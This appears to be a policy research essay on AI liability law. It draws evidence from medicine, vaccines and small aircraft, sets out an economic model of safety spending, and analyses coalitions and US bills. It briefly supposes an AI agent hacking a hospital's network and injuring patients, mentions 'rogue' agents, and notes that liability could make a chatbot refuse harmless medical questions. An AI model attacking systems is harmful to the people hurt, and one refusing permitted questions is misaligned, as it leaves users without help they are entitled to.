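In medicine, liability seems to make some care safer and some needlessly expensive. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied the US military's health system, where active-duty patients treated at military hospitals cannot sue for malpractice but other patients can. It found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of being sued had apparently led doctors to provide care that did little good. Liability might also make AI developers needlessly cautious, for instance by leading them to make a chatbot refuse harmless medical questions.

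But other studies found that patients fared worse when legislators limited damages. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals in five states that capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in similar states that did not. Patient safety generally worsened in the states with new caps.

*First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) used American birth records from 1989 to 2001 and found that complications of labour became more common after states capped damages for pain and suffering, but less common after states limited joint and several liability. A likely explanation is that doctors took more care once they could no longer rely on a richer hospital to pay for their mistakes. If so, the joint and several liability in the Future of Life Institute's bill could make compensation more certain while giving some businesses less reason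 to be careful.

Vaccines show how liability can drive useful products off the market. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court recounted that makers of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced only nine product liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers left the market. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine. In 1986 it charged $11.40 a dose and attributed about $8 of that to liability.

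Congress responded that year with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. Families must now take most claims to a federal no-fault programme before they can sue. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents pays for the awards, which have totalled more than $5 billion. In *Bruesewitz*, the Court held that the Act also bars claims that a vaccine's design was defective.

Vaccines are an extreme case because they also protect people who never take them, whom the manufacturer cannot charge. Similarly, much of the value of the medicine-dose chatbot described earlier goes to people who pay the developer little or nothing. A business that sells an AI agent to large companies can more easily raise its price. The vaccine programme also shows that a government can limit lawsuits and still compensate victims, although a flat tax does not reward a manufacturer for making a safer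 product.

Makers of small planes went through a similar crisis. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 general aviation aircraft, most of them small private planes, in 1978, but about 930 in 1994. Cessna stopped making planes with piston engines in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most suits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old. Cessna then resumed production, and annual shipments rose to about 2,800 by 2000. Liability was probably not the only cause of the decline, because the industry also faced recessions, higher fuel prices and competition from used planes. Shipments also remained far below their 1978 level after the Act.

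*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that the probability of an accident fell by about 14% when planes reached the age at which their makers could no longer be sued. Owners and pilots flew less at night and took more precautions, apparently because they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

This is good evidence that liability to customers can make them less careful, but not much evidence about liability to strangers. A pilot can decide not to fly in bad weather, but a patient cannot stop an AI agent from attacking the hospital's computers. The 1994 Act also exempted claims by people not aboard the plane, so manufacturers remained liable to anyone on the ground. Weil and Arnold, in comments published by the Institute for Law & AI, similarly describe the case for liability as particularly strong when the victims are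 third parties, who cannot negotiate with a developer beforehand.

The evidence therefore favours a rule that protects strangers more than it favours strict liability for every injury to a user. It also gives less reason to worry about liability for products whose makers can charge for most of the benefits those products provide. Consumer advocates mainly want to protect users, many of them children, who cannot be expected to take precautions as a pilot would, so the findings on planes are a weak reason to limit liability for harm to those users.

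### How liability could reduce safety spending

Many AI businesses build on the same model, which evidence from hospitals and aircraft cannot capture. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyses this arrangement mathematically. One developer sells access to its model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The model reduces their costs but sometimes causes accidents, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The developer and the agencies can each pay for extra safety training.

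An agency's cost per booking, before it pays for access to the model, is

c = a + b / nᵝ

Here n is the amount of safety training and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. The exponent β measures how quickly training reduces that cost. All other costs are in a, including the cost of accidents that no amount of training would prevent.

In the basic version, only the agencies pay for accidents. Tsoy then considers what happens if the law makes the developer liable as well. This adds bₚ to the preventable accident costs and aₚ to the unpreventable ones. Spending on safety generally rises or falls with

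(1 − a − aₚ − w) × (b + bₚ)

where w is the cost of running the model and 1 stands for the most that any customer would pay. The second bracket is what safety training could save, so new liability makes training more valuable. The first bracket is the room left for profit. New liability reduces it, which makes the whole business smaller and the training less worthwhile.

Suppose the most any customer would pay for a booking is $100. Running costs and others that training cannot reduce come to $50, and preventable accidents cost $1. The product of the two brackets is (100 − 50) × 1 = 50. A new law adds 10 cents in preventable costs. If it also adds $1 in unpreventable costs, the product rises to (100 − 51) × 1.10 = 53.9, and safety spending goes up. If it adds $6 instead, the product falls to (100 − 56) × 1.10 = 48.4, and safety spending goes down.

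Strict liability is more likely than negligence to produce the second result, because it makes companies pay for accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Tsoy does not compare the two rules, but the model suggests that a developer facing large unavoidable damages might spend less on safety.

Lower spending might not increase injuries, however. In the $6 case, the agencies would sell 12% fewer bookings. If β is 1, preventable accidents per booking would rise by less than 2%, so the total would fall by about a tenth. But customers would lose the benefit of the bookings they no longer made. The earlier debate over strict liability involved the same trade-off.

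Tsoy also considers a law that only divides existing liability between the developer and its customers. If the law moves 60 cents of accident costs per booking from an agency to the developer, the developer raises its fee by 60 cents. Safety spending and profits stay the same. Advocates disagree about whether a clinic or its AI supplier should pay, but the two companies' contract may reverse whatever division the law sets. The division still matters to the patient if one of the two cannot pay.

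The model uses no data from real companies and assumes that accident costs are small compared with revenue. It also leaves out catastrophic risks, so it cannot show whether liability would make a developer more careful about pathogens. It is mainly useful here as a warning that even the direction of the effect depends on what kind of accidents companies have to pay for.

### Dangerous futures

A robust measure must also be worth having if AI becomes very powerful. *AI Preparedness*, a set of policy options for Europe by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, describes five futures that can be used to test this.

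In "Plateau", progress slows and downloadable models spread widely. Courts would mostly deal with familiar injuries, though some victims would never find out who ran the model. Liability should work best in "Big AI", where a few companies control the most capable systems, because victims could identify the companies and collect from them.

Liability is less promising in "Arms Race", where governments competing for military advantage may protect their developers from lawsuits or take them over, and officials care little about damages. Weil also warns that strict rules could push AI development into countries without them. In "Diplomacy", where governments cooperate after a serious incident or clear evidence of danger, they could agree to enforce one another's court judgments. In "Takeoff", AI systems automate their own improvement. The first serious accident might then be too large for any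 court to deal with, and there might be no near miss beforehand.

Liability would probably do little good in the two most dangerous of these futures, but it need not do much harm there either if governments do not rely on it. Someone who expects a takeoff might regret liability if it had replaced a better measure, for example if legislators had treated it as a reason not to require safety tests. Marcus objects to this kind of argument.

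Time may also be short. Kahn relayed an October 2026 Axios report that leading AI executives and researchers considered a major incident inevitable. Because courts are slow, this strengthens the case for passing a liability statute early, but it equally strengthens the case for rules that take effect before an accident.

### Other constituencies' aims and objections

Liability is harder to defend as a shared measure, since none of the bills compared earlier clearly covers the harms that consumer, ethics and catastrophe advocates each worry about. People worried about catastrophe would also need more than liability. Weil points out that a company cannot easily keep others from using its advances in safety research, so it has too little reason to pay for them. Liability makes a company pay for the harm it does but does not reward it for making its rivals' systems safer, so Weil suggests prizes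 and subsidies for that. A related problem arises in Tsoy's model, where a developer's safety training helps all its customers but the developer can collect only part of what the training is worth to them.

Within industry, developers and deployers have opposing interests. The national security constituency could welcome a law that made developers prevent hacking, but might regret one that weakened American companies against China. No current proposal leaves every constituency better off, though some bargain might, such as a cap on damages in return for compulsory insurance.

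Liability has opponents, as the fights over SB 1047 and the Illinois shield showed, but people across the political spectrum support it in general. The opposition appears when someone writes a bill. In September 2026 Senator Hawley responded to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption by proposing to make them liable for what their bots do, and Marcus wrote that he fully agreed. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reported renewed calls for legislation after incidents with AI agents, some during testing, although the European Parliament is divided on the question.

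### Is liability missing from the lists?

If liability is fairly robust, one might expect it on published lists of AI measures that people with different expectations can support. Commentators sometimes assume that such lists omit it, and four published lists offer a partial test.

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for a framework for regulating frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the result, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, in June 2025 after taking comments on a draft. They recommended that developers report incidents to the government, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal and business commentary site. Another Mondaq summary lists whistleblower protection, legal protection for outside safety evaluators, and more disclosure in five areas, including security and pre-release testing.

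Accounts of the report disagree about how it treats liability. According to a Tech Policy Press headline, the report sidestepped it. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel wrote that the report recommended legal consequences for negligence, and that developers who hid known risks could be liable. Both could be right if the report mentions liability as a possible consequence without proposing a rule about who should pay. Weil and Arnold had asked the group to go further and warn that protecting AI companies from liability was risky, because nobody knew how large the dangers were or how well the safeguards worked.

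In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) make the clearest attempt to find agreement between people with opposite expectations of AI. Three of the colleagues had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, while Kapoor and Narayanan had argued that AI would spread gradually, like electricity. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft from conversations with both sides, and the others revised it until it represented their views. The discussion began at a July 2025 workshop, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the near term and found none.

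The essay in Asterisk magazine describes many actions as "sensible in any possible future world", so it uses the robust sense of no-regret. It supports research on controlling AI, independent audits, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Its authors agree that AI should not control critical systems. The essay does not mention liability.

In 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, published a longer list, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They were responding to AI company employees who wanted governments to control the pace of development. Their recommendations include more staff for the government's AI testing centre, defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and tighter controls on chip exports. None would make developers pay for harm, and one would slightly reduce companies' liability by having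 courts promptly dismiss antitrust claims against those that share information about threats.

In *AI Preparedness*, researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, scored more than 40 measures for urgency, political feasibility, difficulty and performance across the five futures. They kept 20, including more computing power, better cyber defence and research on AI safety. Liability is not among them. This might be because they gave lower priority to politically challenging measures, but they kept a unified European capital market despite rating its political feasibility as low.

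| List | Who wrote it | Whom they consulted | Main contents | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Experts convened for California's governor | The public, on a draft | Disclosure, incident reports, outside testing, whistleblower protection | Accounts differ |
| Asterisk | Writers with opposed forecasts of AI progress | Each other | Safety research, audits, limits on AI control of critical systems | Absent, with no reason given |
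| Fist and colleagues | Researchers at an American think tank | No consultation described | Government capacity, defences, export controls, talks with China | Absent; the list concentrates on AI that automates AI research |
| Centre for Future Generations | Researchers at a European think tank | Evaluators who scored the options | Investment, computing power, cyber defence, safety research | Absent, with no specific reason given |

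Liability is therefore missing from three lists, and its place on the fourth is disputed. Four lists are too few to show that consensus lists rarely include it. Think tanks and researchers wrote most of them, and no consumer organisation wrote any. The People-First bill's 71 endorsers produced their own consensus document, centred on liability.

Two other documents add no further evidence. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announces a new research organisation and describes what it will study. It calls for reformed institutions and a society better able to withstand AI's harms, but it does not list agreed measures, so it cannot show whether liability is among them. The Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and non-profits, has held discussions about possible futures and plans to publish recommendations. Participants objected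 most strongly to pausing AI agents already in use, and preferred to address risks through design and regulation before release.

Liability would do fairly well on the five criteria that Fist and colleagues set for their own list. They wanted measures that cost little if the risks prove unlikely, and ordinary compensation mostly meets that condition. They wanted to avoid creating a regulatory body that someone could misuse, and liability can use the existing courts. They also did not want to put cautious companies at a disadvantage. A cautious company should pay less in damages than a careless one, unless the careless one is abroad or has no money.

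Their other two criteria are harder to meet. One is that measures should target only work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, which rules out a general law on chatbot injuries but not strict liability for the most dangerous abilities. The other is that measures should slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and experience with vaccines suggests that broad liability could slow it. A narrow law that made developers pay for harm to third parties from dangerous abilities would come closest to meeting all five criteria.

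## What leaving liability out shows about coalitions

Three of the four consensus lists compared earlier leave liability out, although it does fairly well on several of the criteria such lists use. Three more documents add to this small sample. *The Elite Eight* (2025), by the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, presents eight proposals that the group considered useful and feasible because stakeholders supported them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends "win-win" measures that would reduce risk without slowing innovation. Liability is missing from both but appears in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement of principles endorsed by unions, religious groups, consumer advocates and people worried about catastrophe.

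The table sets out four possible reasons for leaving liability out. Each implies something about the lists that the others do not.

| Possible reason | What the record should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Authors treat industry's consent as necessary | Liability is missing where authors look for industry's agreement and present where they do not |
| Authors doubt that liability works | Authors who leave it out argue against it, and would leave it out even if industry accepted it |
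| Authors put easier measures first | Other difficult measures are missing too, and liability appears as a later step |
| Supporters disagree about its design | Even lists that only supporters wrote omit liability or leave out the details |

### Scattered victims and a few companies

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group often defeats a much larger one. Suppose a liability law would move $200 million a year in losses from the public to five AI developers. Each developer would lose $40 million a year, so it would be willing to spend $1 million fighting the law. Each of 100 million people would gain only $2 a year. Few of them would write to a senator for $2, especially since they would get it whether they wrote or not.

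After an accident, the loss falls on particular families, and some of them organise. Megan Garcia's foundation, for example, endorsed the declaration. Personal injury lawyers also have a concentrated interest in liability, because they usually take a share of what their clients win. But the people whom AI will injure in future do not yet know that they will be injured, so they cannot organise.

Public support for liability is broad but may not produce much lobbying. The declaration's website reports that 72% of 1,004 likely voters thought AI companies should be legally responsible for harms. Respondents chose between opposing statements, according to the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026). Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, and the institute itself campaigns for liability.

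The political scientist James Q. Wilson extended this reasoning in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking whether a policy's costs and benefits are each concentrated on a small group or spread widely. The table lists his four types of politics, with examples from AI.

| | Benefits spread widely | Benefits concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs spread widely** | Majoritarian: tax-funded defences against pandemics | Client: a shield that protects developers from lawsuits |
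| **Costs concentrated** | Entrepreneurial: making developers pay for harm to strangers | Interest-group: moving liability from hospitals to developers |

Entrepreneurial policies face organised opponents and have few organised supporters. Wilson thought they usually needed a skilled campaigner who could use a scandal or crisis to rouse the public. The classic example is Ralph Nader, who has also endorsed the declaration. His attacks on unsafe cars helped bring about the federal car safety law of 1966. The Hugging Face breach gave Senator Hawley a similar opportunity. Wilson's types describe tendencies, however. The Illinois liability shield should have been an easy case of client politics, but it stalled after Anthropic opposed it.

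### Whose agreement is needed

George Tsebelis, another political scientist, defined a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. The more veto players there are, and the more they disagree, the fewer changes all of them will accept. For most federal laws in the United States, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, though two-thirds of each chamber can override the president's veto.

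AI companies cannot veto legislation, though they can try to persuade someone who can. But if a consensus list includes only measures that industry accepts, industry gains a veto over that list.

Other kinds of coalition give industry less power. A legislator needs only enough votes to pass a law, and can ignore groups whose votes aren't needed. A coalition could also consist of the people who bear the harm, whether or not they belong to an organisation. Job applicants rejected by software would then have a say, but developers would not. Nobody can consult the future victims of a pandemic, however, so advocates would have to speak for them.

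The next table shows how much the choice of coalition matters. The positions are invented, and the numbers in brackets are each constituency's votes in an imaginary 100-seat legislature, where a law needs 51 votes to pass.

| Measure | Consumer (20) | Ethics (15) | Catastrophe (10) | Industry (35) | National security (20) | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | For | For | For | For | For | 100 |
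| Developer liability | For | For | For | Against | For | 65 |
| Public register of government AI | For | For | For | For | Against | 80 |
| Chip export controls | For | Against | For | Against | For | 50 |

If all five constituencies must agree, the consensus set contains only incident reporting. Removing only industry adds liability, and removing only the national security constituency adds the public register. Removing any one of the consumer, ethics or catastrophe advocates changes nothing. Export controls are included only if industry and ethics advocates are both removed.

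Removing a member from a coalition can lengthen the list of measures that all its members support, but cannot shorten it. A coalition without AI developers will therefore tend to have a longer list, though the extra measures are not necessarily better.

Under a majority vote, liability instead passes easily despite industry's opposition. The register also passes, but export controls fall one vote short. The consumer, ethics and national security groups have 55 votes between them, enough to pass liability even if catastrophe advocates voted against it. Those three groups could therefore drop anything that only catastrophe advocates wanted, such as punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

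### Did industry have a veto?

The Center for AI Policy's list fits the consent explanation well. It cites companies or business groups in support of seven of the eight proposals. For the eighth, a requirement to publish risk management frameworks, it notes that most leading developers have already published them. The list also cites think tanks and a bipartisan bill, but no consumer or civil rights organisation.

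Even so, the list goes further than the companies did, because it would require independent experts to test the most capable models before release. In the statements it cites, the companies favour government testing and shared standards, but none of them asks for compulsory tests.

Winter and Bullock did not need any company's signature, but their criteria have a similar effect. They chose measures that would put only "negligible burdens on AI companies", with taxpayers bearing most of the cost. Liability cannot meet that standard once a company's systems have caused serious harm, because it is meant to make the company pay.

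As the consent explanation predicts, liability appears in the declaration, which no frontier developer is listed as endorsing. Dozens of small businesses did sign it. Under the declaration, developers and deployers would be liable for defects, misrepresented capabilities and inadequate safety controls. They could not avoid responsibility by blaming an AI system, and executives could face criminal penalties if their systems caused catastrophic harm.

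But this comparison does not prove that industry's absence made the difference, because people who already support liability are more likely to write and endorse such a declaration. The Future of Life Institute, which signed the declaration, also calls for strict liability in *Vision into Action*, a list it wrote alone.

The Asterisk essay sought agreement between people with opposed forecasts of AI, not between companies and their critics, yet it also left liability out. The need for companies' consent therefore cannot explain every omission. California's SB 53 is a better example of industry's influence because, as Winshell reported, legislators traded away its liability provisions.

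### The test of chip export controls

Neither list leaves out every measure that a large technology company opposes, since both include chip export controls. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, loses sales because of the controls, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in 2025. Yet the Center for AI Policy wants stronger enforcement, and the Institute for Progress list calls for tighter controls.

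A weaker version of the consent explanation still holds, because AI developers can gain from the chip export controls that hurt Nvidia. According to LawAI, Amodei's September essay proposes these controls as one way to slow Chinese AI development. The Center for AI Policy quotes the US Chamber of Commerce as wanting more resources for the agency that enforces the controls. A broad liability law, by contrast, could make every frontier developer a defendant.

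Winter and Bullock's position on state laws follows a similar pattern. They opposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in 2025. The investor Andreessen Horowitz supported the moratorium, but Anthropic opposed it. This shows that Winter and Bullock are willing to take sides when industry is divided, but not what they would do if frontier developers were united.

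Export controls are not a perfect comparison with liability. The Center for AI Policy asked for $75 million a year, plus a one-time payment of $100 million, to enforce existing controls, and that is a smaller request than a new liability law. The controls also have strong support from the national security constituency, which may be why the lists keep them, whatever AI developers think.

### Doubts about liability, and easier measures

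Some writers on AI policy doubt that liability is a good idea. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work* warns that tort liability could bring software's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". Someone who believes this would leave liability off a list even if every developer accepted it.

There is little evidence that those who left liability out believe it. The Asterisk essay gives no reason for the omission, and Winter and Bullock do not argue against liability in their recommendations. Winter directs LawAI, which published Weil and Arnold's comments defending liability. Winter and Bullock's main argument even supports liability to some extent, because they think governments are bad at predicting technology and should react to what happens, as courts do. Their real objection may be to what liability would cost companies, and that objection is hard to separate from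 the wish for industry's consent.

The record partly supports the idea that easier measures come first. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and major liability proposals in Congress followed. Winter and Bullock also propose that companies first disclose information and auditors then check it.

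But liability is not a later step in their sequence, and some lists include other difficult measures. The Center for AI Policy wants mandatory testing, and the Centre for Future Generations kept a unified European capital market despite its low political feasibility. The order of events is not clear evidence either. SB 1047 included liability before any of the three states had passed its frontier AI law, and the bills about AI agents followed a series of incidents that might have prompted them anyway.

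### Agreeing on a law without agreeing on why

Disagreement about design would be less of an obstacle if supporters could agree on a law while disagreeing about its purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorised agreement. Two judges might agree that a landlord must repair a staircase, one because tenants have rights and the other because repairs cost less than accidents, without settling which reason is right.

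In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. They wanted scholars worried about AI's current harms to cooperate with those worried about its long-term dangers. Such agreements suit urgent problems where the deeper dispute is unlikely to end soon. One of their historical examples is the scientists and other experts who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. By agreeing on concrete policies and building ties with officials, these experts helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems.

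Stix and Maas suggested four areas for cooperation: scientists' norms about research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. They did not include liability, even though they were not trying to satisfy industry. This is further evidence that wanting industry's consent is not the only reason for omitting liability, although they said their examples were not exhaustive.

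Liability seems well suited to this kind of agreement, since some supporters want redress and others want deterrence, but the details of the law depend on which aim it serves. An advocate who mainly wants compensation might accept a no-fault fund that pays every victim promptly. Someone who wants deterrence would object if careless and careful developers paid the same into it.

Stix and Maas warn that a badly drafted agreement may rest on vague principles that hide disagreements about what to do. The declaration has this problem because it does not specify whether a victim must prove negligence, how developers and deployers should divide the cost, or whether companies must carry insurance. One signatory, the Project Liberty Institute, wrote that some provisions on liability "will need elaboration" before they can become policy.

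The declaration therefore supports part of the design explanation. Disagreement about the details did not stop its supporters from listing liability, but it may be why they left the details out. A paper limited to concrete recommendations might have omitted liability for the same reason. Supporters who all endorse developer liability today may also oppose one another when a legislator has to choose between strict liability and negligence.

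### The case for including industry

An industry veto over a list can be reasonable, because developers know far more about their models than outsiders do and may see that a rule is impossible to follow or easy to evade. Bommasani and colleagues argued that good policy could protect consumers while drawing on industry's expertise. When the Biden administration proposed that developers report their safety tests and security measures to the government, OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the content and timing of the reports and stressed that officials must keep them secure. Winter and Bullock, who describe this episode, estimate that the rule would have required about five companies to send an email every few months.

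Companies may also be more willing to comply with rules they helped to write. This matters because regulators cannot watch every training run, and plaintiffs' lawyers depend on records that the developer keeps. A developer that considers the law unfair can do the minimum, keep fewer records and fight every request for documents, while one that accepts it may report problems that nobody else would have found.

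The remaining argument is that a law industry accepts may last longer. A law that passes by a few votes over industry's objections may be repealed after the next election, and companies that expect repeal have little reason to invest in complying. The Price-Anderson Act has lasted since 1957, perhaps partly because its cap on liability made it acceptable to the nuclear industry. An AI law that lasts for decades could prevent more harm than a stricter one that is repealed after two years.

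Critics reply that companies will use their place in the negotiations to weaken the rules. The declaration opposes giving AI companies undue influence over the rules that govern them. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) points out that Anthropic had long justified building advanced AI partly on the grounds that doing so would earn it influence over policy in Washington. Hashim argues that the company then used that influence to circulate a bill that is weaker than the leading proposal in Congress and might make it harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release.

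Laws that companies accept may also require little that is new. Winter and Bullock note that the California and New York laws essentially made developers publish the kinds of documents they already published voluntarily. Industry's acceptance also does not guarantee that a rule will last. According to the same essay, the companies did not object to the basic idea of the Biden administration's reporting rule, but some conservatives objected to its legal basis. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

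Companies' expertise is a good reason to consult them, but not to give them a veto. A list could include liability alongside industry's objections, so that readers can judge the objections themselves. Compliance and durability are better reasons to bargain, since a company that opposes unlimited liability might accept a capped version. But omitting liability from the start gives up the chance to ask for anything in return.

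### The government's turn to liability

Scott Bessent and David Sacks disagree with most advocates of liability about new rules, although their statements in September 2026 appeared to bring powerful new supporters into the coalition. Both prefer existing liability law, as Eastland reported, while most advocates want new rules and many also want regulation. Bessent was also arguing against a broader exemption than Amodei had requested. Bracken (2026), in *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, reported that Amodei's plan asked for a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety.

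Congress is also divided. Hawley held a hearing on AI agents on September 30, and Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his call for new regulation as at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party. Two Republicans on the panel, Rick Scott and Joni Ernst, stressed competition with China, while Democrats focused on mandatory safety standards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the senators that existing tort law could hold AI companies accountable but encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability.

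Suppose an AI agent hacks into a hospital's network and injures patients. If the developer knew this was likely and ignored the danger, nearly everyone in the new coalition would make the developer pay. If the developer was merely careless, patients could sue under existing law. Hawley's bill might not help them, because Roll Call describes it as covering "reckless" design. Stanciuc, however, describes a duty to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. If the developer took every reasonable precaution, patients could recover under Lori Trahan's draft but probably not under Hawley's bill or existing negligence law.

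The supporters therefore agree most about reckless developers, whom negligence law already covers when someone is physically injured. A new law would make the most difference for careful developers, about whom the supporters disagree.

Some proposals could divide even people who agree about the standard of care. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), a draft from Senate negotiators would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. A consumer advocate might welcome the duty but oppose the bill if it removed stronger state-law rights. The administration's position is also complicated. According to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, its Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report serious incidents. This is different from protecting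 companies from victims' lawsuits, but it means the administration will sometimes reduce penalties in return for information.

A few legislators have formed bipartisan coalitions around actual texts, such as Hawley and Murphy's hacking bill. The SAFE AI Act draft, which combines liability with government evaluations, comes from Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three main frontier AI bills, including this draft, would override stronger state laws, and they call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

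So far, the government's shift has done more to unite opponents of immunity than to build a majority for a particular liability law. Uniting them still matters, because existing tort law remains in force until someone changes it. People who disagree about strict liability can vote together to block a broad shield for developers without agreeing on an alternative.
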